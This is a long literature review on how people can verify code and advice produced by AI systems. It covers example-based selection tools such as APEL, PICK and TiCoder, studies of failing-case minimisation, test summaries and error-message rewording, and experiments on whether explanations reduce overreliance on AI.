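The students helped most with the hard requests, where Codex's first choice was usually wrong but the correct query was nearly always on its list. They could not have scored above 88% overall, because APEL only chooses among the candidates it has. If all the candidates share a mistake, no input will make their outputs differ because of it.

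Only 72% of the students' individual answers were right. If APEL had discarded every query that conflicted with an answer, the correct query would have survived three independent answers 37% of the time (0.72³). Instead, APEL gave conflicting queries less weight and combined several people's answers, which made up for many of these errors. It also estimated how reliable each student was from how well their answers agreed with the other students' answers and with Codex.

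The tie with the experts is less impressive than it sounds. The experts had written their queries from scratch, while the students only had to help choose from 16 candidates. The answer key also came partly from APEL. Two of the researchers used it to correct 61 of the 240 expert labels, which is why the experts scored 75%. The dataset's corresponding author endorsed the corrections, but the key could still contain mistakes that none of APEL's questions exposed.

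A reader of the code could easily miss some of the corrected mistakes. A query for the youngest person returned only one name when two people were tied. Another was supposed to count each singer's concerts but left out singers who had given none.

One request, to find the recording company that was founded first, had no correct query because the database had founding dates only for orchestras. The experts' query returned the company that worked with the oldest orchestra. The students' multiple-choice questions had no option for "not enough information", but one student pointed out the problem in a comment.

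Small examples weren't always easy to judge, either. One question required adding 170,115 and 50,456. Another required counting Kyle's friends in a database that contained two Kyles, and some students lost time guessing what the request meant. Some also found the work boring and said they would not want to do it again.

### Choosing a pattern by voting

PICK, the tool that Prasad and colleagues built for regular expressions and similar languages, replaces the probabilities with votes. If the person accepts a string, each candidate pattern gets a vote in favour if it matches the string and a vote against if it doesn't. If the person rejects a string, the patterns that match it get a vote against and the rest get no vote, so a pattern can't win just because the person rejected everything else. PICK eliminates a pattern once it has two votes against it.

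In this sample run, the person wants a pattern for Unix file paths:

| String | Person's verdict | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Pattern 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | Accept | For | Against | Against | For |
| ../a/ | Accept | Against | For | Against (out) | For |
| /a | Accept | For | Against (out) | – | For |
| // | Reject | Against (out) | – | – | No vote |

Four judgements leave only the fourth pattern. In early trials, a single vote against a pattern eliminated it, and many people ended up with no patterns left. Requiring two votes lets people make one mistake, but this only works if the candidates differ on at least two strings. The patterns a* and a+, for instance, differ only on the empty string. The released version of PICK lowers the threshold in such cases, so a single mistake can eliminate the right pattern.

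In the main experiment, crowd workers with some programming experience had to find the right pattern for each of four descriptions. One group of 50 chose from a list of four patterns and saw no examples. Two other groups of 50 judged strings in PICK, and only one of those groups could see the patterns.

| Problem | List only | Examples and list | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of a's and b's with a b in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
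| Valid 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Valid dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

Examples made a large and statistically significant difference on the first and third problems. On the first, 19 of the 50 people who saw only the list chose a pattern that accepts only words of even length, so it wrongly rejects "aba", which has a b in its only even position. On the date problem, 19 of the 50 chose a pattern that gives January 30 days and April 31. None of the 13 people in this group who regularly used regular expressions got both problems right.

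On the time problem, only the group that never saw the patterns did significantly better than the list-only group (p = 0.024). The paper's text reports no significant difference on this problem, but its results table shows one. With eight such comparisons in the study, a p-value of 0.024 is weak evidence. There was no significant gain on the variable-name problem.

Seeing the patterns made no significant difference to people who were judging examples. This is evidence that people can choose code without reading it, at least when a few short strings are enough to tell the candidates apart.

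The result for dates may overstate how well PICK works, however. Since no candidate was correct, people succeeded by eliminating all of them, and someone who misjudged a few strings could do this by accident. The early trials suggest that this happened often. People who read the list had to conclude deliberately that every option was wrong.

### Access policies and coloured lights

A similar experiment used access-control policies, which are rules about who may do what with which files or machines. Participants judged individual requests, such as whether a teaching assistant may grade an assignment a student has submitted.

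| Policy | List only | Examples and list | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Both groups that judged examples did significantly better on the accounting policy. Only the group that also saw the list did significantly better on grading (p = 0.043), and neither group did on technology. People who used PICK were two to four times as likely to reject every policy, while the others more often settled on a wrong policy that resembled the right one. Prasad and colleagues had not planned this comparison and did not test it statistically. If the difference holds up, PICK's failures are safer for an overseer, who would know to start again instead of using a faulty policy.

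The third experiment used linear temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen over time. One problem was to find the formula for a rule about coloured lights: if red is on at any moment, blue must be on at that moment or later. An easy mistake is to choose a formula that applies the rule only to the first moment. That formula accepts a sequence in which red first comes on at the second moment and blue never comes on, while the correct formula rejects it. Participants saw pictures of such sequences but never saw the formulas.

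These 50 crowd workers, who did not need to know the logic, got 56% of the answers right. In two earlier studies, people trained in the logic got 43% and 44% on the same problems. But the trained people had to write a formula themselves, while the crowd workers' answers were used only to pick one from a list that always included a correct formula. The significant advantage also came from just one of the three problems. The experiment shows that novices can use examples to choose a formula, but not that examples can replace training.

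Prasad and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The policies were far smaller than real ones, which can cover hundreds of roles, although a request stays short however long the policy grows. All the descriptions were clearly worded, so the experiments don't cover vague ones that lead the model to write poor candidates. Some participants may have asked a language model for help. The researchers did not report completion times because crowd workers may do other things during a task.

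### When the person can read the code too

Judging examples can also help programmers, who could in principle read the candidate programs. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) introduced TiCoder, a tool that has a language model write test cases as well as programs. TiCoder runs every test on every program and ranks highest the test that comes closest to splitting the programs in half. The person then says whether that test should pass or fail. If the split is even, either answer removes about half the programs.

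Fifteen programmers from industry and universities each completed three tasks. In every task they had to find the one correct function among five that did the same job, or say that none was correct. They used a different version of the assistant each time:

| Assistant | Average correctness | Average time (seconds) | Self-reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five functions | 0.40 | 328 | 45 |
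| First asks whether two tests should pass or fail | 0.84 | 284 | 28 |
| First asks for the right output of two tests | 0.64 | 254 | 30 |

The improvement from 0.40 to 0.84 is significant, but the improvement to 0.64 and the differences in time are not. Both versions with tests significantly reduced mental load.

Correct answers about the tests eliminated one or two of the four faulty functions, so these participants had fewer functions to read. They also kept the tests as a starting point for their own checks. Some of the programmers who saw all five functions wrote tests but failed to find an input that exposed the bug. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of judging an example from the value of having fewer candidates and a useful test.

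People may approve a wrong answer when the assistant proposes it. One function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list [1, 2, 4, 6] with the correct answer, 0, agreed with it. When the assistant left the answer blank, half of the participants wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have caught the mistake if the assistant had proposed 3 itself. In another task, everyone correctly rejected a test that accepted "Hello_world" as two lowercase words, but the capital letter makes that mistake easy to see.

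TiCoder also permanently discards the correct function if the person gives a single wrong answer about a test. Fakhoury and colleagues call this a critical risk and recommend letting people skip tests they are unsure about.

### Reading a description instead

Software can translate code into ordinary language for people who cannot read it. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) compared this approach with asking users questions about examples. The tool in the study generated a program to extract data from a text file after the user had highlighted a few pieces of that data. Many different programs usually fitted the highlights, so the user had to check that the tool had chosen the right one.

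The 29 participants, whose programming experience ranged from none to almost 20 years, used three versions of the tool to extract data from a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log from a biology laboratory. The basic version only highlighted the data the program would extract. The second also described the program in English and offered alternatives for each part. The third instead searched the file for places where likely programs would extract different text, and had participants choose which text it should highlight.

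Both additions significantly reduced errors without changing how long the work took. Participants slightly preferred the questions for confidence in the result, which surprised Mayer and colleagues because earlier users had asked to see the programs. They suggest this is because a person reading the description has to notice a mistake before correcting it, whereas the questions lead directly to the doubtful places.

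This is close to a direct comparison of descriptions with examples, but the descriptions were not very good. One described the text as ending "at the first occurrence of end of Camel Case in the second line". People could also point at an alternative in the description and see how the highlighting would change, so they had concrete results too.

More recent evidence suggests that even an accurate description may not help people notice a mistake. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a result has the properties it should. Participants saw short functions, all of them correct, and judged whether each assertion a language model had written was right for its function.

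Participants caught only 49% of the incorrect assertions (the hit rate) and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate). Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and more experienced programmers did no better.

Most of the assertions came with an English comment summarizing what they checked. Even comments that matched the assertion exactly did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment. Vague comments that left out a condition led to significantly worse judgements than exact ones, and made people more confident than no comment did (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

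One function returned the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1], but the faulty assertion required [1, 1]. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion realised that it was wrong. A tool could have shown them this pair of lists, but the experiment didn't test that.

In a follow-up, ten developers thought aloud as they made 50 such judgements. In 29 cases they decided that the assertion was wrong, and in 18 of those they worked through an example on which it would fail. But in 14 of the 18 they already suspected a mistake and used the example to confirm it. People who suspect nothing may rarely look for a counterexample, which is a reason to have software look for one. Kaufman and Murali did not give anyone a ready-made counterexample, so their study doesn't show how much it would have helped.

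### A more careful kind of description

In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that people should check descriptions of code rather than tests. Tests cover only some of what a program does and can miss rare situations. In data analysis, a person may also not know the right output. For example, someone may not know what return an investment strategy should have made last year, but still know which days' prices it is allowed to use.

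Their tool translates code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so the description keeps details that an ordinary summary might lose. A typical line is "Normalize input_values with scale = 2.0 then return to normalized". A language model compares the description with the original request, highlights doubtful lines and asks the user about them. The answers then guide repairs to the code.

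To see how many mistakes such descriptions could reveal, two experienced programmers examined about 200 failures from each of two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They judged that a person who didn't know Python could recognise 82% of DeepSeek's failures and 83% of Claude's from the description. But the programmers could see the failing tests and error messages, so they were judging whether a mistake was visible to someone who already knew about it, which is easier than finding it.

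The tool raised the share of correct programs from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. In these tests, a language model that could see a correct solution played the user, so the figures measure how much the code improves when the user's answers are well informed, not whether ordinary people can give such answers.

Only eight people took part in the main study with real users, four of them experienced programmers. Each method had just 16 attempts, two on each of eight tasks. Participants rated the new tool higher than TiCoder and two other methods at helping them find problems and understand the code, and found it less work than TiCoder. It slowed people down on short tasks.

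The new tool and TiCoder also differ in more than their use of descriptions or tests. Yuan and colleagues picked tasks that the model had failed at first, and their tool could rewrite the code in response to what people said. TiCoder, as Fakhoury and colleagues designed it, mainly selects from programs the model has already written, so it helps little when all of them are wrong. The new tool also highlights questions to show people where to look, so its advantage may come from the questions as much as from the descriptions.

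### The comparison nobody has made

The table shows what each study used as its alternative to judging examples:

| Study | Alternative to judging examples |
|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Accepting the model's first choice |
| Prasad and colleagues | Reading a list of patterns or policies; for temporal logic, trained people's own formulas |
| Fakhoury and colleagues | Reading five functions, with the option of running them |
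| Mayer and colleagues | Looking at the extracted data, with or without an English description of the program |
| Yuan and colleagues | Answering questions about a description, about the request or about comments in the code |

None of them compares examples with a clear, correct explanation of how the candidates differ. For the two pet queries, one sentence could be enough: "The first query treats different students with the same first name as one person." Someone who read it might reject the faulty query as reliably as someone who saw the two Alices, and perhaps faster.

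But somebody has to write that sentence correctly, and a person who can't read the code can't check it. APEL can find the database with two Alices without knowing which query is correct, because it only has to run both queries and compare their results. A fair experiment would randomly give people the database, the sentence or both, and would include some false sentences.

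## What makes a failing case easy to use, and does an added explanation help?

A failing case seems easier to use when it makes the program do less, but the smallest possible case can suggest a repair that is too narrow. Written summaries of test cases helped people fix more bugs in one experiment. Having a language model reword error messages mostly did not help, although people preferred the new wording.

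### Shortening a failing case

Failing cases often contain a lot of irrelevant material. A program might crash on a spreadsheet of 5,000 rows because of two of them. Delta debugging can find those two rows automatically. It removes part of the input, runs the program again, and keeps the shorter input if the program still fails. If the failure disappears, it puts the part back and tries removing another. When it can't remove any more parts of one size, it moves on to smaller parts.

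Suppose a function should drop repeated items from a list, but it compares each item only with the one just before it. Given the list 4, 7, 1, 9, 2, 7, 5, 3, it should drop the second 7, but it returns all eight numbers. Delta debugging could shorten the list like this:

| Numbers removed | List that remains | Does the function still fail? |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 1, 9 | 2, 7, 5, 3 | No |
| 2, 7, 5, 3 | 4, 7, 1, 9 | No |
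| 4, 7 | 1, 9, 2, 7, 5, 3 | No |
| 1, 9 | 4, 7, 2, 7, 5, 3 | **Yes** |
| 2, 7 | 4, 7, 5, 3 | No |
| 5, 3 | 4, 7, 2, 7 | **Yes** |
| 4 | 7, 2, 7 | **Yes** |
| First 7 | 2, 7 | No |
| 2 | 7, 7 | No |
| Last 7 | 7, 2 | No |

After each "yes", the procedure continues from the shorter list. The result is 7, 2, 7. Removing any one of these numbers makes the function's answer correct, so the failure needs two equal items with something between them. In general, the procedure guarantees only that removing any single remaining piece would make the failure disappear. A completely different, shorter input might also fail.

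Every row of the table also needs a verdict. A crash is enough to show that the program failed, but detecting a wrong answer requires an oracle that supplies the right answer for each shortened list. APEL doesn't need an oracle when it shrinks a database, because it only has to check that its candidate queries still disagree.

Programmers can shorten a sequence of actions in the same way. Daka (2015) describes a method that does this for calls to a program by combining delta debugging with static slicing, which analyses the code to discard calls that can't affect the failure.

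### The smallest case can mislead

A programmer who sees only 7, 2, 7 might decide that the function misses repeats two places apart, and make it compare each item with the previous two. The new version would handle 7, 2, 7 but still fail on the original list, where the 7s are four places apart.

Some students made a mistake of this kind in an experiment with Alloy, a model finder, which takes a set of rules and produces example situations that the rules permit. Alloy can also look for a counterexample, a situation that obeys the rules but breaks a property the user expected to hold. Ordinary Alloy shows whichever situations its search finds first. *Aluminum* (Nelson, Saghafi and colleagues, 2013) modified it to show only minimal situations, which contain nothing unnecessary.

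Danas, Nelson and colleagues (2017), in *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, tested minimal counterexamples on students in an advanced logic course. The students had written rules for reference counting, a method of freeing computer memory that releases a block once nothing refers to it, and so never releases blocks that refer to each other in a loop. They looked at counterexamples containing such loops and had to write a rule banning the loops. One group saw only minimal counterexamples, and the other only maximal ones, which contain as much as the size limit allows.

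| | Minimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Students assigned | 35 | 25 |
| Went back to ordinary Alloy | 28 | 10 |
| Banned loops of every size | 3 | 2 |
| Banned only blocks that refer to themselves | 3 | 5 |
| Made an irrelevant change | 1 | 8 |

The smallest possible loop is a block that refers to itself, and three of the seven students who kept using minimal counterexamples banned only that kind of loop. Maximal counterexamples did not prevent this mistake. The first maximal counterexample also contained loops of two and three blocks, but its three self-referring blocks stood out in the diagram, and Alloy drew each two-block loop as a single line with an arrowhead at both ends.

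Too few students remained for the experiment to show which kind was better. It also had no group that saw ordinary output from the start, so it can't show that either kind was worse than an arbitrary counterexample. The clearest result is the number of students who gave up. Many told the researchers that the output frustrated them. The thesis *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* reports several studies of crowd workers in which minimal counterexamples helped in some cases and did harm in others.

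### Short runs and meaningless names

A short input can still leave a person with a lot to follow, because a one-line test can make a program run thousands of lines of code. In *An Empirical Study about the Effectiveness of Debugging When Random Test Cases Are Used* (2012), Ceccato, Marchetto and colleagues compared tests that people had written with tests from Randoop, a tool that strings together random calls. Students were asked to debug four faults in each of two Java programs, with one failing test per fault. They used hand-written tests for one program and generated tests for the other.

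The 20 students who completed both sessions fixed an average of 0.55 more of the four faults with the generated tests (p = 0.03), and also fixed more faults per minute. This is surprising because the generated tests were full of meaningless names, such as a letter followed by a number, and did not match anything a user would do.

The two kinds of test were about the same length, but the hand-written ones made the program run 559 more lines on average. Ceccato and colleagues think the shorter runs explain why students did better with Randoop's tests. That is plausible, but the tests also differed in other ways, and nobody varied run length separately. The researchers also had to alter some faults so that Randoop's tests could reveal them. A fault that appears only after a long series of steps might have no short failing case.

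Ceccato, Marchetto and colleagues reached a weaker conclusion from a larger set of experiments in *Do Automatically Generated Test Cases Make Debugging Easier?* (2015). They added a second test generator and more experienced participants, for a total of 55 people including those from 2012. They concluded that generated tests were as useful as hand-written ones, and more useful on average for less experienced developers. In 2012, the more experienced students had seemed to gain most, so it remains unclear who benefits from simpler tests.

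### Contrast with something that works

A failing case may be easier to interpret beside a similar case that works. *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output* (Dyer, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) tested a related idea with crowd workers, who had to infer hidden rules from pictures. In one task, about blobs cooking dinner, the rules included "exactly two blobs must always be cooking" and "a blob has at most one child".

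Some participants saw 12 situations that the rules permitted, one at a time, as a model finder would normally show them. Others saw eight permitted situations and four that were clearly labelled as excluded, each of which broke exactly one rule. Everyone then judged whether eight new situations were permitted. Each group had about 30 people for each set of rules.

| Rules | Correct after permitted situations only | Correct after permitted and excluded situations |
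|---|---|---|
| Blobs singing and eating | 69% | 77% |
| Blobs cooking dinner | 69% | 84% |
| A spaceship's route | 72% | 76% |

Only the improvement in the dinner task was statistically significant (p = 0.001). People who made any mistakes could study the examples again and retake the test. On the second test, those who had seen only permitted situations did about as well as the others on two of the three sets of rules. But a perfect score on the first test excused people from the second, and far fewer of those who had seen only permitted situations had got one.

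Seeing excluded situations did not make people significantly better at picking the true rules from a written list. They may have become better at judging cases but not at saying what was wrong with them, which would matter to an overseer who has to request a repair.

Showing several permitted situations on screen together made little difference. Dyer and colleagues tried a stronger form of contrast, a button that changed an excluded situation into a very similar permitted one. The button seemed to help in the spaceship task, the most complicated of the three, but not significantly. In the singing task, people with the button did significantly worse on the second test than those who saw only permitted situations.

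Six students who thought aloud while doing similar tasks showed how contrast might work. They guessed which rule an excluded situation broke, then checked that no permitted situation broke it. This strategy depends on thinking of the right rule. When Dyer and colleagues tried a more complicated set of rules about a town's houses, banks and roads, 29 crowd workers did no better than chance, even though they saw excluded situations beside permitted ones.

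These participants were learning rules, not looking for bugs. Rawal and colleagues did give people pairs of passing and failing inputs from faulty programs, but the pairs significantly helped only one group, and only with speed. Neither experiment compared a failing case alone with a failing case paired with a passing one.

### Explaining a failing run

Engineers have particular trouble with counterexamples from model checkers. These programs search a description of a system for a sequence of steps that breaks a requirement, such as one that leaves two sets of traffic lights green at once. The counterexample is the whole sequence, so it may have many steps and list the value of every variable at each one.

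*Understanding counterexamples with explain* calls such counterexamples "often lengthy and difficult to understand". An engineer has to work out what happened, check that the fault isn't in the requirement, and then find and correct the error. The tool it describes helps locate the error by measuring how much different runs of a C program differ from each other.

Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) studied Bosch engineers who work with safety-critical car systems. The engineers had difficulty understanding formal notation and interpreting verification results. They were more comfortable with an explained counterexample than with the model checker's raw output. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (2023), the experiment tested a single group of engineers before and after. Without a second group that kept working with raw output, some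 of the change could have come from practice. Feeling more comfortable also doesn't mean that the engineers were better at finding the error.

Highlighting is another way to explain a failure, and Danas and colleagues tested two versions of it. Students saw a set of rules that wrongly kept a cat called Kitty Bacon out of a club. For 28 students, Alloy highlighted rules that together excluded him in every possible situation. For 35 others, a related tool highlighted only the rules that excluded him in the situation on screen.

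Among students with the broader highlighting, 79% chose the right repair, compared with 66% of the others. Six students with the narrower highlighting, but none with the broader, chose a repair that broke another part of the rules. Danas and colleagues suspect that the extra highlight, although unnecessary, made students think about the wider effects of a change.

But the result reversed when crowd workers read rules in plain English and had to identify which one made a particular situation impossible. With the narrower highlighting, 54% chose the right rule in one task and 73% in another, compared with 18% and 43% with the broader highlighting. Extra context may help people plan a repair but distract them when they only have to find the cause. Still, 46% of the people who saw the narrower highlighting in the first task chose a different rule, even though only one was highlighted.

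### Tests with written summaries

The best evidence for adding words to concrete cases comes from *The Impact of Test Case Summaries on Bug Fixing Performance* (Panichella et al., 2016). Thirty people, seven of them professional developers, worked on two Java classes, each containing five bugs that earlier researchers had planted. Participants had up to 45 minutes per class and received automatically generated tests for both, with written summaries for only one.

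One test created a command-line option with the description "1W|^" and checked that the program returned the same description. The summary described this in plain English, listed which conditions in the code were true or false during the test, and gave an estimate of how much of the code the test covered. It also described the class as a whole.

| Class | Median bugs fixed without summaries | Median bugs fixed with summaries | p-value |
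|---|---|---|---|
| List of whole numbers | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.014 |
| Fractions | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | below 0.01 |

These differences are large. A randomly chosen person with summaries would have fixed more bugs than a randomly chosen person without them about three times out of four, counting ties as half. According to the paper's abstract, developers found twice as many bugs, but the medians show this for only one of the two classes.

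None of these tests failed at first, because the test generator had run the faulty code and recorded whatever it did as the expected result. Participants had to notice that some of the recorded results were wrong. An overseer who sees examples of what an AI's code does and has to judge whether the results are correct is in a similar position. Participants didn't know how many bugs there were or where to look, but they did know they were supposed to fix some.

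The experiment can't show which part of the summaries helped. A good description of the class alone might have been enough, and no group received the summaries without the tests. An earlier experiment by Fraser and colleagues found that similar tests without summaries did not help developers detect more bugs than testing by hand. Together, the results suggest that people may get little from concrete cases they can't easily interpret.

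Summaries also made the tests easier to understand, with 46% of participants rating them highly for this, compared with 15% without summaries. In this experiment, participants liked the summaries and achieved more with them.

### Better wording without better repairs

Experiments with error messages show that people can like an explanation that hardly helps them. In *Not the Silver Bullet*, Santos and Becker (2024) gave 106 first-year students six short C programs that would not compile. For each program, a student saw either the compiler's standard message, an explanation written by one of the researchers, or the standard message followed by an explanation from GPT-4. The two explanations always suggested equivalent fixes, and GPT-4's included the whole corrected program.

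| Mistake in the program | GPT-4's explanation against the compiler's message | Hand-written explanation against the compiler's message |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keyword for defining a constant | 5 seconds faster | **44 seconds faster** |
| Reserved word used as a name | **29 seconds faster** | **63 seconds faster** |
| Function with a missing parameter | **15 seconds slower** | 1 second faster |
| Missing curly brace | 51 seconds faster | **122 seconds faster** |
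| Changing a constant | 6 seconds faster | **53 seconds faster** |
| Assignment written backwards | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The times are differences between medians, and bold marks a statistically significant difference. GPT-4's explanations helped significantly with one program and slowed students down with another. The hand-written explanations also beat GPT-4's on four programs, although the figure in the paper's conclusion is five. Students fixed the program in 98% of attempts, so the experiment mainly measured speed.

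On a scale from −2 to 2, students rated GPT-4's explanations 0.69 points higher than the compiler's messages, and the hand-written explanations 1.27 points higher. The hand-written explanations were also the most effective, so students' preferences were of some use as a guide. But a company that asked only whether users preferred GPT-4's explanations to the compiler's messages would have got a misleadingly positive answer.

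Length may explain part of the difference. The hand-written explanations named the error, showed the relevant line and suggested a repair, and they were judged the right length in 88% of responses. GPT-4's explanations came after the compiler's original message, so some students may have stopped reading before reaching the useful part. The hand-written explanations also had an advantage that no real compiler has, because the researcher who wrote them had created the mistakes.

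*Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026) found a similar gap between how easy error messages were to read and how much they helped. In the study, 103 crowd workers each tried to repair one short Python program using Python's own error message, a brief rewrite that focused on what to do, or a longer rewrite that explained the reasoning. People found the brief rewrites easier to read and less demanding than the standard messages, but neither rewrite significantly increased the number of successful repairs or reduced the time they took.

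| Message | Repaired by more skilled participants | Repaired by less skilled participants | Repaired by all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's own | 68% | 46% | 60% |
| Brief rewrite | 82% | 54% | 71% |
| Longer rewrite | 90% | 42% | 73% |

The study found no reliable evidence that the rewrites helped, but with only about 35 people per message, it could easily have missed a real improvement of 10 percentage points or more. Rewrites may help most when the original message is misleading. For one program, Python's message pointed to the wrong line. Among the more skilled participants, two of the six who saw that message succeeded, compared with nine of the eleven who saw a rewrite. Moraru and colleagues also cite a large randomised study in which GPT-generated messages seemed to reduce the number of extra attempts.

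Both experiments used language models much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. The programs had already failed with an error message, so nobody had to detect a problem, and nobody received an input on which a program ran but gave a wrong answer. The experiments tested how to word an explanation, not whether adding one to a counterexample helps.

Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, had language models explain 12 bugs, scored the explanations, and then had the models attempt repairs with and without them. Repairs tended to be more successful with better explanations, but the worst explanations could leave a model less successful than it was with none. Specific evidence, such as the code and the failing test, improved the explanations most, and too much background made them vaguer. The study didn't measure whether bad explanations would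 mislead people in the same way.

### How much support each feature has

A failing case may be easier to use when a person can follow the failure step by step. An exam in which Seidel and colleagues showed students failing runs of OCaml programs offers some support for this. Ceccato and colleagues also noticed in 2012 that the gap between simple and complicated tests was smaller among students who used a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program, more. But those students were in a separate round of the experiment, and only four people in the other round completed both sessions.

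| Feature | Support | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| A short run | Moderate | Generated and hand-written tests differed in more than the length of the run |
| The smallest possible case | Mixed | It can suggest too narrow a repair, and most students abandoned it |
| Contrast with a passing case | Weak to moderate | The clearest gain came from learning rules, not finding bugs |
| A traceable run | Weak to moderate | The alternative was a confusing compiler message |
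| Words that describe a specific case | Moderate | One experiment with 30 people, whose summaries also described the class |
| Friendlier wording of an error message | Strong for preference, weak for repairs | The language models were weak, and hand-written messages did much better |

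## Do explanations and summaries alone help people catch an AI's mistakes?

On average, explanations and summaries alone help people catch an AI's mistakes very little. Explanations tend to make people agree with the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong, so they can raise the number of correct decisions without helping anyone spot a mistake. The main exceptions are explanations that people can check much faster than they could solve the problem themselves.

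Most of this research uses tasks other than programming. People judge reviews, prices, exam questions or mazes with an AI's help, and researchers compare answers that come with an explanation to answers that don't. None of these experiments directly compares explanations with counterexamples, although one comes close.

### How accuracy can rise while people miss more mistakes

In the standard experiment, some people decide alone, some see an AI's answer, and some see the answer with an explanation. The researchers know the right answers, so they can score people separately on the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong.

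Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, used a version of this design without the first group. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time, as judged by three car experts. Half also read a reason for the advice. In a separate split of the same people, half saw what GPT-5.1 had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, as well as its overall verdict.

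| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% | 62.4% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% | 65.4% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 64.2% | 65.0% |

The explanations significantly improved overall accuracy, but only because people accepted more of the right advice. The small rise in overreliance, from 60.0% to 62.3%, could easily be chance. The separate verdicts significantly increased overreliance, but overall accuracy also rose by about two percentage points, which was not a significant change. When an AI is right three times out of four, agreeing with it more often raises accuracy even if the extra agreement is indiscriminate. Someone who accepted all the advice without reading a listing would have scored 75%, well above any of these groups.

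The same display could lower overall accuracy with a less accurate AI. If the AI is right with probability p and people react as they did in this experiment, the separate verdicts change overall accuracy by 4.9p − 6.1(1 − p) percentage points. Accuracy therefore improves only if the AI is right more than about 55% of the time. For the explanations, the break-even point is about 33%. Readers can't learn much from average accuracy about how well people catch errors unless the researchers also report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

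People also treated agreement between the separate verdicts as a sign that the advice was right, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen listings where agreement didn't indicate this. Seeing the verdicts conflict did not change people's decisions. Agreement might be a more useful clue in a real system.

### Explanations that persuade

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in almost all of these experiments, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people got 51.1% right alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone got 87.0%. An explanation could produce such a gain just by persuading people to defer to the AI.

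Bansal and colleagues therefore chose problems on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to classify beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer reasoning questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others saw both of these and an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a highlighted passage or set of words. For the test questions, the researchers wrote short arguments, including arguments for wrong answers.

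On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, better than either alone. Adding highlights for the AI's answer left the score almost unchanged at 88%. In all three tasks, adding explanations did not significantly improve scores over showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

This result combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and test questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, though, when the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights were about 5 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could classify these reviews correctly by themselves, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely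 on it less.

The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with the AI in those cases, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. People preferred highlights picked by a researcher to those picked by the software, but did no better with them. As with reworded error messages, people's preferences were a poor guide to what helped.

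### When checking is easier than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) were more optimistic in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people have little reason to check it. An explanation should reduce overreliance when the problem is hard but the explanation is easy to check.

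They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached. An AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The drawn route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 squares wide), but not in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right...") did not help in mazes of any size. The written directions took much more work to follow on the maze than the drawn route did. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze.

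In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but each saw only three wrong answers, so the true rate of overreliance could still be several percent. Of all these experiments, this version comes closest to showing people a counterexample, because the blue line marks a specific place where the AI's answer goes wrong, but the software could draw that line only because it had already found the mistake.

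Fok and Weld (2023) generalized this idea in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the person can verify the answer by reading that sentence. But if the AI says that a film review is positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the person can't verify the answer from the highlight, because the rest of the review may call the film terrible.

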